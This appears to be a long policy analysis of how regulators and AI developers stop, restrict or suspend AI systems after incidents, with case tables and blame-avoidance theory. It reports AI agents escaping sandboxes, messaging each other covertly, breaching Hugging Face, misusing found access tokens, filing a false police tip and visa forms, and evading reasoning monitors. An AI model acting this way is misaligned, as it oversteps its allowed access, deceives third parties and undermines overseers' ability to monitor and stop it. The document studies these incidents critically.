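Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares Cruise's suspension with the federal recall of two million Teslas in December 2023 over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature. The recall was an over-the-air software update that added alerts and restrictions to make drivers pay attention, and every car stayed on the road. Unlike Cruise's cars, however, the Teslas had drivers who could take over.

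The California DMV does not always start with a limited measure. In 2021 it suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit after a crash in which nobody was hurt. The DMV's handling of Cruise is a good example of a graduated response, but it doesn't show that the DMV had a policy of graduating its responses.

### Grok's sexualised images

Many regulators faced Grok's deepfakes in the same fortnight, which gives a rare chance to compare their responses. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women but also some children, and it posted the results publicly. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images, but anyone who paid could still make them.

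Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, the first country to do so, and Malaysia followed the next day. Both gave warning first. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, and it found that their replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. Indonesian officials had said publicly that week that they might block the service. Malaysia's block therefore followed a milder measure that had failed, although the regulator had allowed only days for it to work. Indonesia's block is harder to classify, because a public warning gives a company less to respond to than a formal notice does.

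Both blocks covered all of Grok, not just its image tools. A national authority can tell internet providers to cut off a service, but only xAI could disable a single function, so restricting the image tools alone depended on the company's cooperation. Users could also get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom could eventually have asked a court to block the service, but it did not begin with that step. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep documents relating to Grok, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Garante, which had stopped ChatGPT within ten days of a data leak, issued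 a formal warning about Grok and similar services on 8 January. The harm to the people in the pictures was arguably far worse than anything in the ChatGPT case, so severity alone does not explain when the Garante orders a service to stop.

The most important change came on 14 January, when X said it would stop Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. By then two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened an investigation, and California's attorney general had announced another that same day. It is unclear which of these actions led X to make the change. The blocks probably put immediate pressure on X to act, but it had far more to lose from a British or EU fine than from a few weeks without Grok in Malaysia.

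Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after 12 days. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after 22 days, once X had promised further safeguards in writing. The British and EU investigations were still open then. Reporters who tested Grok in early February could still get it to produce sexualised images. Both countries had lifted their blocks in response to incomplete changes, and the slower British and EU investigations were better placed to find out whether those changes worked.

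### Requests and reminders from Brussels

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. As a first step, its AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 developers in late August, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency.

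These requests look more like a new supervisor making first contact with companies than a reaction to that summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents. Most went to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one, but it said it was already in close contact with both.

Regulators responded to an actual incident in September. On the 5th, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The filing date matters because the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about this one for weeks. On 11 September researchers published details of an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems,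 a software package site.

When a journalist asked about the incidents that same day, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could demand that they reduce risks and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

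Regnier described a power but did not say the Commission would use it. Before issuing such an order, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments. By mid-September, the Commission had restricted nothing. The EU's cybersecurity agency had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, which at least gave European officials a way to check the developers' claims. There is no public sign that Regnier's reminder changed either company's systems. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but even mentioning one in a headline, as he did, can make a cautious regulator look severe.

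### The White House and Anthropic's October disclosure

The US government had a chance to treat Anthropic as it had in June. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department about visa applications that one of its models had filed during testing. The next day the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour it had found. Its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

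In one test, Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It tried to use a local government's property map but could not click through the site properly. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, it found access tokens in the website's settings file and used them to take the map data directly from the server.

The false police tip came from a test in which Claude interacted with randomly chosen websites. On 18 July it reached a page where Philadelphia's police collect information about unsolved murders. It filled in the form, posing as a witness who had seen someone matching the description near the scene. Its instructions forbade it to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not specifically forbid submitting forms. The police classed the tip as spam and did not pass it on to investigators, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *白宫指Anthropic模型到政府网站耍诈 强制AI业者通报补救安全事故*.

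Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security breaches it had disclosed earlier in the year. It withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request, but the known facts mostly support its assessment. The delay is more troubling. According to Hoefer, Anthropic noticed the police tip only in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised it for taking so long. The form's filter happened to catch this tip. A more convincing tip could have taken up weeks of detectives' time, or put an innocent person under suspicion, before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

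The White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced days earlier. The task force said that developers have a national-security obligation to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. It also demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with the public and the organisations affected, provide redress to those harmed, and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. But the task force named no penalties or means of enforcement, as Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

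The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The members discussed no new laws or rules, so for the moment the duty to report rested on a public statement and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

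In June the government cut off two models over a jailbreak with no confirmed victim. But in October, after Anthropic's models had filed false documents with a federal department and a police force, officials asked for reports. This was partly because the visa applications came from an unreleased research model, so there was no public service to withdraw, and Anthropic said the activity had already stopped. The government could still have ordered a halt to the kind of testing that led to these actions, or asked Anthropic to keep its agents off live government websites until it had better monitoring. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it considered either.

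### How often regulators order a stop

Most of these cases are well known, several of them because a regulator stopped something. Suspensions get more news coverage than warning letters, which may never become public. A fair test needs a larger set of incidents, chosen without regard to how regulators responded.

Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database and had two language models from rival companies separately code what had stopped the system in each, if anything. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Private organisations stopped it in 76 cases, regulators or other executive authorities in 58, courts in 41, internet platforms and cloud providers in 34, and automatic cut-offs inside the system in 32.

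Administrative stops occurred in just under 5% of incidents. This is evidence against the idea that regulators routinely suspend AI systems, but weaker evidence about what they do first. Perez did not record the order of measures, so his figures do not distinguish Cruise's suspension from an immediate ban. He also did not count how many of the 1,213 incidents regulators examined.

Many regulators had no power to order a stop. Perez judged that in 506 of the incidents without a stop, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use. Without those 506, administrative stops make up about 8% of all remaining incidents. This adjustment is crude because the missing authority was not always a regulator's, but it suggests that a lack of power explains only part of the low rate.

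The coding also has weaknesses. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but Perez changed five of the 24 harder cases he checked from among those. His rule that a withdrawal after a completed harm is not a stop is hard to apply consistently. He counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018 as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots a few days after one ran into a child. A looser rule would count more cases as stops, while settling the models' disagreements differently would raise the share without any stop to about 86%.

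Stops of all kinds were more common in incidents involving agents, which act on their own, than in those involving systems without such autonomy (32% against 18%). Perez counts self-driving cars as agents, and he warns that autonomy was among the least reliable variables he coded. If the pattern is real, the rate for chatbots and image generators may be a poor guide to how regulators will treat agents.

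Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, studied responses to incidents more broadly. They collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found mitigating actions in 6,893 of them. A language model sorted the actions into 32 types, with up to five per article, giving 23,994 labels. About 40% of the labels fell into types missing from an earlier classification, which was based on published frameworks rather than real incidents.

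The new types behind that 40% include restrictions and suspensions, but also lawsuits, fines, government investigations, compensation, staff training and flat denials of responsibility. Even the narrower types mix mild and severe measures. Taking a whole service offline has the same label as removing one feature, and suspending a project has the same label as limiting it in one region. Because the classification was not designed to separate withdrawal from restriction, it can't be used to calculate how often people withdraw AI systems. Counting articles instead of incidents would also distort such a rate, because a dramatic shutdown generates more articles than a quiet fix.

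The individual cases are therefore still the best evidence about the order of measures.

| Case | Trigger | First measure | Later measures | Time to resolution | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data leak; privacy and age concerns | Stop on processing Italians' data | Conditions for return; €15 million fine, reportedly annulled | 29 days to return | Privacy notice, objection form, age screen |
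| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Doubts about data use and storage in China | Questions | Stop on processing after two days; investigation | No quick return as with ChatGPT | Little visible change |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Collision with a fire engine | Request to halve the fleet | Suspension after a second, worse crash | Permits not restored by December 2024 | Software recall of 950 cars |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Two notices | Block | 12 days from block to return | Limits on editing pictures of real people, after pressure from several countries |
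| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | The same | Public warning | Block | 22 days from block to return | The same, plus a written promise |
| Grok, UK and EU, 2026 | The same | Questions (UK); order to keep documents (EU) | Formal investigations | Still open when the last of the two blocks ended | The same |
| OpenAI's agents, EU, 2026 | Agents' use of a wiki and attack on RubyGems | Talks with OpenAI and a public reminder of recall powers | None by mid-September | Open | No public change |
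| Anthropic's test models, US, 2026 | Visa forms and a false police tip | Demand for disclosure and remedy | Plan for a reporting system | Activity had ceased before the demand | Reporting expected of all developers |

Regulators do not generally suspend first. Of the eight other responses, only the one to ChatGPT began with a suspension, and adding Fable 5 makes two out of nine. Famous cases probably overstate how often regulators suspend, so the true share is likely lower, unless many suspensions go unreported.

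Regulators usually start with a question, a notice or a request, but they may allow very little time for a response. Italy's Garante wrote to DeepSeek two days before blocking it, and Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first notice. Few regulators tried an intermediate measure, though California capped the size of Cruise's fleet and South Korea halted new downloads of DeepSeek.

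## How developers have responded to their own incidents

A developer can take measures milder than a block on its own, while a regulator often has to ask the developer for them. The developer can end one test run, delay a stage of training, withdraw a model from its own staff, or release it without its most dangerous functions. But every stop delays its research and lets competitors gain on it, so one would expect developers to choose narrow measures and to choose them late. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did so in 2026, although in September OpenAI stopped far more of its work than the incident involved.

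Nearly all of these measures applied to unreleased models. Neither company took a public model offline over the incidents described here. Anthropic did withdraw Fable 5 from customers, but it did so because the government ordered it to.

### A model that worked around its limits

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use an unreleased model that could work on a hard problem for very long periods without supervision. The model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the same persistence also led it to break restrictions. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on a public site.

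OpenAI paused internal use of the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access.

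OpenAI's pause was narrow, and the model returned under closer supervision, which seems to have suited the problem. But outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's judgment that the model was ready to return. The company gave no figures for the replays and did not say how long the pause had lasted. It judged everything the monitor missed to be minor, yet one of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on a machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI also notes that a model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay, so a replay with no misbehaviour may be partly luck.

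OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had been taking cybersecurity tests, where OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors.

### Nearly eight weeks to stop the Hugging Face agents

The incident began in training runs in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who handled the next problem never learned how significant this was. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. OpenAI closed the routes it had found, rebuilt the service by 8 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents regained internet access the same day, and by 11 July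 they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert.

The early-July restart looks like a worse mistake than the slow detection. The tests had already stopped, so OpenAI had already been through some of the disruption of a pause. It let them resume once the service worked again, before anyone had worked out what the agents were doing with it. A rule that the tests could resume only once the cause of the outage was understood would probably have kept them off for longer. Better monitoring would also have helped, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

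Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it quarantined the model that had driven most of the attack and later deactivated it, as Fortune (2026) reports. It also paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then opened a more limited route for running code and reviewed the remaining work item by item.

OpenAI made headlines with a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the pause had already taken place, but gave no start or end date. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated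 Press report, places the start in July.

OpenAI's pause covered only part of its work. Smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing when it announced the pause (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August and that some small experimental runs were still on hold in September. Even so, the company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

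Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. Both conditions are sensible, but OpenAI published no threshold for either and decided for itself when the evidence was good enough. Two outside groups that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face agents on 26 August, two days before the run restarted. They examined why the agents had misbehaved, not whether the repaired environment was safe.

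OpenAI also adopted a rule that favours stopping. When a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert, on-call staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a control-first rule on a small scale, and it seems a good one, because pausing one run by mistake does little harm.

### Astra and its successor

A test result, not an incident, led to the next slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the new controls, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. The company paused only the internal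 work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, with safety research among the first due to resume.

The clearest exit condition in the OpenAI record allowed a piece of work to resume once it had moved into an environment with the listed controls. Two engineers looking at the same set-up should mostly agree on whether it qualified, but outsiders couldn't inspect it.

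On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version that refuses more cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

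OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI relies heavily on reading that reasoning, so one of its main safeguards became weaker in its most dangerous model. The company replies that Astra breaks fewer limits in the first place. That may well outweigh the weaker monitoring, but the evidence for this claim comes largely from tests in which a capable model might recognise that someone is watching.

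Outsiders can check the Astra release better than any of the pauses, because anyone with an account can try to get past the model's refusals. By mid-September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing the model. Neither check covers OpenAI's internal controls.

OpenAI did not repeat this approach with the next version. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved the release, as Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the company's tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The hold was complete, though it applied only to a launch. OpenAI knew that a partial launch was possible because it had just released Astra in stages. But withholding cyber functions mainly protects against dangerous users, and it does much less about a model that exceeds its instructions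 while working for ordinary ones. A complete hold therefore seems reasonable here, even if narrower options were available.

### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Its sandbox was supposed to keep it off the internet, but the model found a gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The answers were mostly useless, and nobody has reported any harm from them.

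The incident tested OpenAI's new procedures, which worked only in part. According to the company's incident report, reviewed in *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026), a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued. Staff were unsure whether they should stop it, and someone did so by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

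OpenAI then paused all training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. This was by far its broadest pause of the year. It seems to have applied only inside the company, since OpenAI later said it had restarted training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. The pause became public on 25 September, hours after the company said it was reviewing cases in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The Los Angeles Times reported the two announcements together, but OpenAI's account links the pause to the 20 September run.

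OpenAI told the public that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In its incident report, it said more specifically that before starting a new run it would verify that it had closed the gap and do more *red-teaming*, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. It also decided not to continue training the model involved, even though training had already been penalising this behaviour. Zinner points out that OpenAI was much vaguer about repairing the failed shutdown, arguably the more worrying fault.

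Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI did not disclose this until three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models now train without live internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI said it had also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

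During red-teaming, teams of OpenAI's own agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws before restarting. It reported finding no way onto the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice.

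Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed that it met its conditions. METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in its internal systems during a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Their review shows that outside experts can find problems in these systems when a company gives them access, though it would not have settled whether the restart was safe.

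### Anthropic's narrower stops

Anthropic's models had also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) distinguishes this from OpenAI's case because someone had accidentally left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, and they had not broken out of anything. Such a fault is easier to repair, which makes a full suspension harder to justify.

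Anthropic restricted particular kinds of work. It halted its external cybersecurity evaluations from 23 July, and it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks before resuming most of them. It described both steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

In mid-August, more than three weeks after halting its external evaluations, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. This was consistent, since stopping some tests is not the same as pausing a model. When OpenAI announced a pause four days later, Axios presented the two companies as moving apart, but their conduct differed less than their announcements suggested.

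The July halt also seems to have been too narrow. It stopped only cybersecurity evaluations, but models in several kinds of tests could reach real websites when they shouldn't have. One of the models whose behaviour Anthropic disclosed in October had filed visa forms on a live government website in August, during a different kind of test.

The companies had reasons to be seen pausing as well as reasons to continue. Both were preparing to go public, and Fortune (2026) describes them as apparently competing to look the most attentive to safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. He expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify its models' behaviour.

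### What the companies had promised

OpenAI's main commitment is in its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023 and revised since. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, the company promises to reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

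This explains the slowdown on Astra, which OpenAI presented as required by the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It explains the response to the Hugging Face incident much less well. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If it belonged at the same level, the requirement for safeguards during development did not apply to it. OpenAI also never intended to release it, so the most serious incident of the year probably fell into a gap in the policy. Capability thresholds are a poor trigger for incident response, because a model below the threshold can still do a lot of damage in a badly guarded test.

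Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August. The gap is a good reason to do so. But a company that rewrites its rules while some of its training is on hold under them can also make that training easier to restart, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a change improved the rules or only made them more convenient for the company.

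Before the incidents, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to its models' capabilities, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

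The argument for the change is that a developer who stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one, leaving the world no safer. The objection is that the new version matters least when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The old pledge was weak too, because Anthropic decided which safeguards were adequate, but employees and journalists could at least point to the pledge if the company broke it.

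Anthropic halted some work that summer, which shows that a company may do so without such a pledge. These halts were much smaller than a pause in development, so they don't show what Anthropic would do if stopping threatened its competitive position against OpenAI.

### Too late, or too selective to tell?

The OpenAI measures differ a good deal in scope, but outsiders could check very few of them.

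| OpenAI measure | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Internal use of one model | Not stated | Better results on replayed failures | No |
| After Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest run | Two weeks; until 28 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring; more evidence of good behaviour | No |
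| Astra in development | Work without the new security controls | From 7 August, lifted task by task | Meeting the listed controls | No |
| GPT-6 Astra release | Strongest cyber functions for most users | Open-ended | Gradual expansion to defenders | Partly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Open-ended | Presumably, staying within its authorised scope | No |
| September pause | Training, testing and internal tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Closing the gap; further red-teaming | No |

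Developers show little sign of stopping too readily. The most likely exception is the September pause, which halted a great deal of work after an incident with no known victim. But red-teamers found several more ways out during those 11 days, so the breadth of the pause looks justified in hindsight.

The evidence that developers stop too late is stronger. OpenAI began stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face nearly eight weeks after the first sightings, and it restarted their tests in between. Anthropic noticed its model's false police tip more than two months after the model sent it. OpenAI did better later, stopping the September run within hours, though not as fast as it had planned.

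It is much harder to say how often this happens, because the companies choose what to disclose and when. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only afterwards, and Anthropic took more than five weeks to describe the halt it began in July. A late stop becomes public when somebody gets hurt or an outside organisation complains. If a monitor raises an alarm but staff let the run continue and nothing goes wrong, the only record is in the company's own logs.

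## Why institutions choose suspension before lesser measures

Regulators began with a suspension in only two of the nine responses compared earlier: Italy's order against ChatGPT and the US order against Fable 5. Developers mostly suspended late, and they suspended as little as they could. A good explanation of why some institutions suspend first should therefore also explain why most of the responses were more restrained.

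Most of the possible explanations come from work on medicines, toxic waste and public administration. Several may apply to the same suspension order.

### Unequal blame

An official who has to decide about a risky AI system can make two mistakes.

| | The system is dangerous | The system is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| The official stops it | Correct, but few people notice a harm that never happened | Needless stop: many users each lose a little |
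| The official leaves it running | Missed danger: there are victims, and a record of who let it continue | Correct, and nobody notices |

An official who mainly wants to keep their job has reason to prefer a needless suspension to a missed danger. Journalists can usually find out who knew about a missed danger and when, but it is hard to prove that nothing would have gone wrong without the suspension.

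The general argument goes back to Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), which holds that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Hood's *The Blame Game* traced the same behaviour through every level of government. Boerbaitz's review of the book, also titled *The Blame Game*, lists three ways Hood says blame can be avoided: managing how an event looks, handing responsibility to someone else, and choosing policies that leave little to blame. Suspension can be a policy of the third kind.

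The best-known evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. In 1974 its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* quotes a former FDA official, Miller, whose supervisor agreed that a drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, telling him, "Think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." This is one anecdote from a critic of the agency. But according to a Hoover Institution article, a former commissioner, Donald Kennedy, also thought the system rewarded such decisions and said individual regulators were not wholly to blame.

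Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, describe the imbalance with a simple model. A drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its benefits and lowers it by *r* through its side effects. A regulator who counts deaths the drug causes more heavily than deaths it could prevent multiplies *r* by a weight *w*, and approves the drug only if *i* is at least *w* × *r*. With a weight of 1.5, a drug with a 15% chance of saving the patient and a 10% chance of killing them only just passes, although it raises the chance of survival by five percentage points. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set the weight at 1, but they think the FDA sets it higher, partly to avoid blame.

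The imbalance can be reduced. A 1992 law gave the FDA review deadlines, along with fees from drug companies to pay for faster work. The median review time for a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 months in 2003. The agency still lagged on some drugs, and approved the cancer drug Eloxatin in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had done so.

This argument fits AI incidents less well, because a new drug is off the market until the FDA acts, whereas an AI system is usually already in use when something goes wrong. Its users know what they lose in a suspension, and they complain. Suspending the system is also now the act, and leaving it running is the omission. If people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue, that tendency should make an AI regulator slower to suspend.

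Unequal blame should therefore make officials cautious before a launch and hesitant to act after it, until someone gives them a specific warning. From then on, doing nothing is a decision they may have to defend. Amazon's chief executive gave the US Treasury Secretary such a warning about Fable 5, and the order followed a day later. Even then, suspension is only one way to avoid blame. Weaver's list of strategies also includes passing the buck and keeping a problem off the agenda, both of which make suspension less likely.

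### Vivid harms and unknown odds

When a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and much less on how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) named this tendency and argued that it affects governments too, because frightened citizens demand protection and officials provide it.

Sunstein's clearest evidence is a study by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. If the outcome was losing $20, the median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. If it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. Sunstein himself asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, students who read a plain description offered 173% more on average, and students who read a gruesome one offered 81%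 more. He expected this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

Sunstein finds the same pattern in legislation. In Love Canal, a community beside an abandoned waste site, the local health department publicised controlled studies that showed little evidence of illness from the waste. Residents remained just as worried, and legislators passed a clean-up law without carefully considering how likely the harm was.

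If probability neglect drives AI decisions, we would expect officials to react to how frightening a report sounds, change their minds slowly when evidence makes the harm look less likely, and hold out for complete safety, since people will pay far more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%. The Fable 5 talks fit this fairly well, as a presidential adviser compared the jailbroken model to a cyber weapon and officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. The response to Grok's sexualised images is a poor fit, because most regulators began by asking questions even though the images were at least as disturbing as a software flaw. The experiments also mostly tested ordinary people making hypothetical payments, and Sunstein expects experts to give more weight to probability.

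He also allows that worst-case thinking can be rational. If nobody can put a probability on the outcomes, it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule known as *maximin*. On 12 June, the worst result of leaving Fable 5 online was that attackers would get the full abilities of Mythos 5. The worst result of stopping it may have looked like a few weeks of lost service. An official who reasoned this way would have chosen to stop it, and would not have been neglecting probability, because no reliable estimate was available.

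The maximin defence of suspension has two problems. Suspension has its own worst case, because defenders also lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. And maximin gives no reason to prefer suspension to a narrower measure that prevents the same disaster, although an official who distrusts every filter may doubt that such a measure exists.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that uncertainty can favour going ahead. Suppose two drugs have the same expected risk, but one is well understood and the other is not. A regulator who can revisit the decision should prefer the less understood drug, because patients can keep using it if it turns out safer than expected and the regulator can withdraw it if it turns out worse. The argument works for AI only if the early harm is small, someone is watching for it, and the failure can be reversed.

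### Agencies with only an off-switch

A much simpler explanation is that an agency uses the powers it has. If the law lets officials only permit or forbid a product, a worried official will forbid it.

Washington had no settled system for controlling AI models when it issued the export-control order against Fable 5. As Rozenshtein notes, the Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the export-control list, but President Trump rescinded that rule on returning to office. After that, export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. Commerce officials may have had no binding measure except the one-off licence requirement, which in practice worked as a suspension.

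Drug regulation offers some support from outside AI, since the FDA has milder tools than a ban once a drug is on sale. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite figures showing that, of 548 new drugs the agency approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later received a boxed warning about serious risks and 16 left the market. These figures show that an agency with a strong reputation for caution will use intermediate measures when it has them. They don't show that the FDA would have banned the 45 drugs if it couldn't have required warnings, because many of them were probably worth their risks.

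On this explanation, an agency with only a drastic power should do nothing about most incidents, because a ban would be excessive, and impose one when an incident seems bad enough. That pattern matches the AI record better than a general preference for suspension does. The explanation also covers Malaysia and Indonesia, which blocked all of Grok because they could not disable its image tools alone. It fails for Italy's order against ChatGPT. The Garante later issued a warning about Grok, and nothing suggests that it lacked the power to warn OpenAI in 2023.

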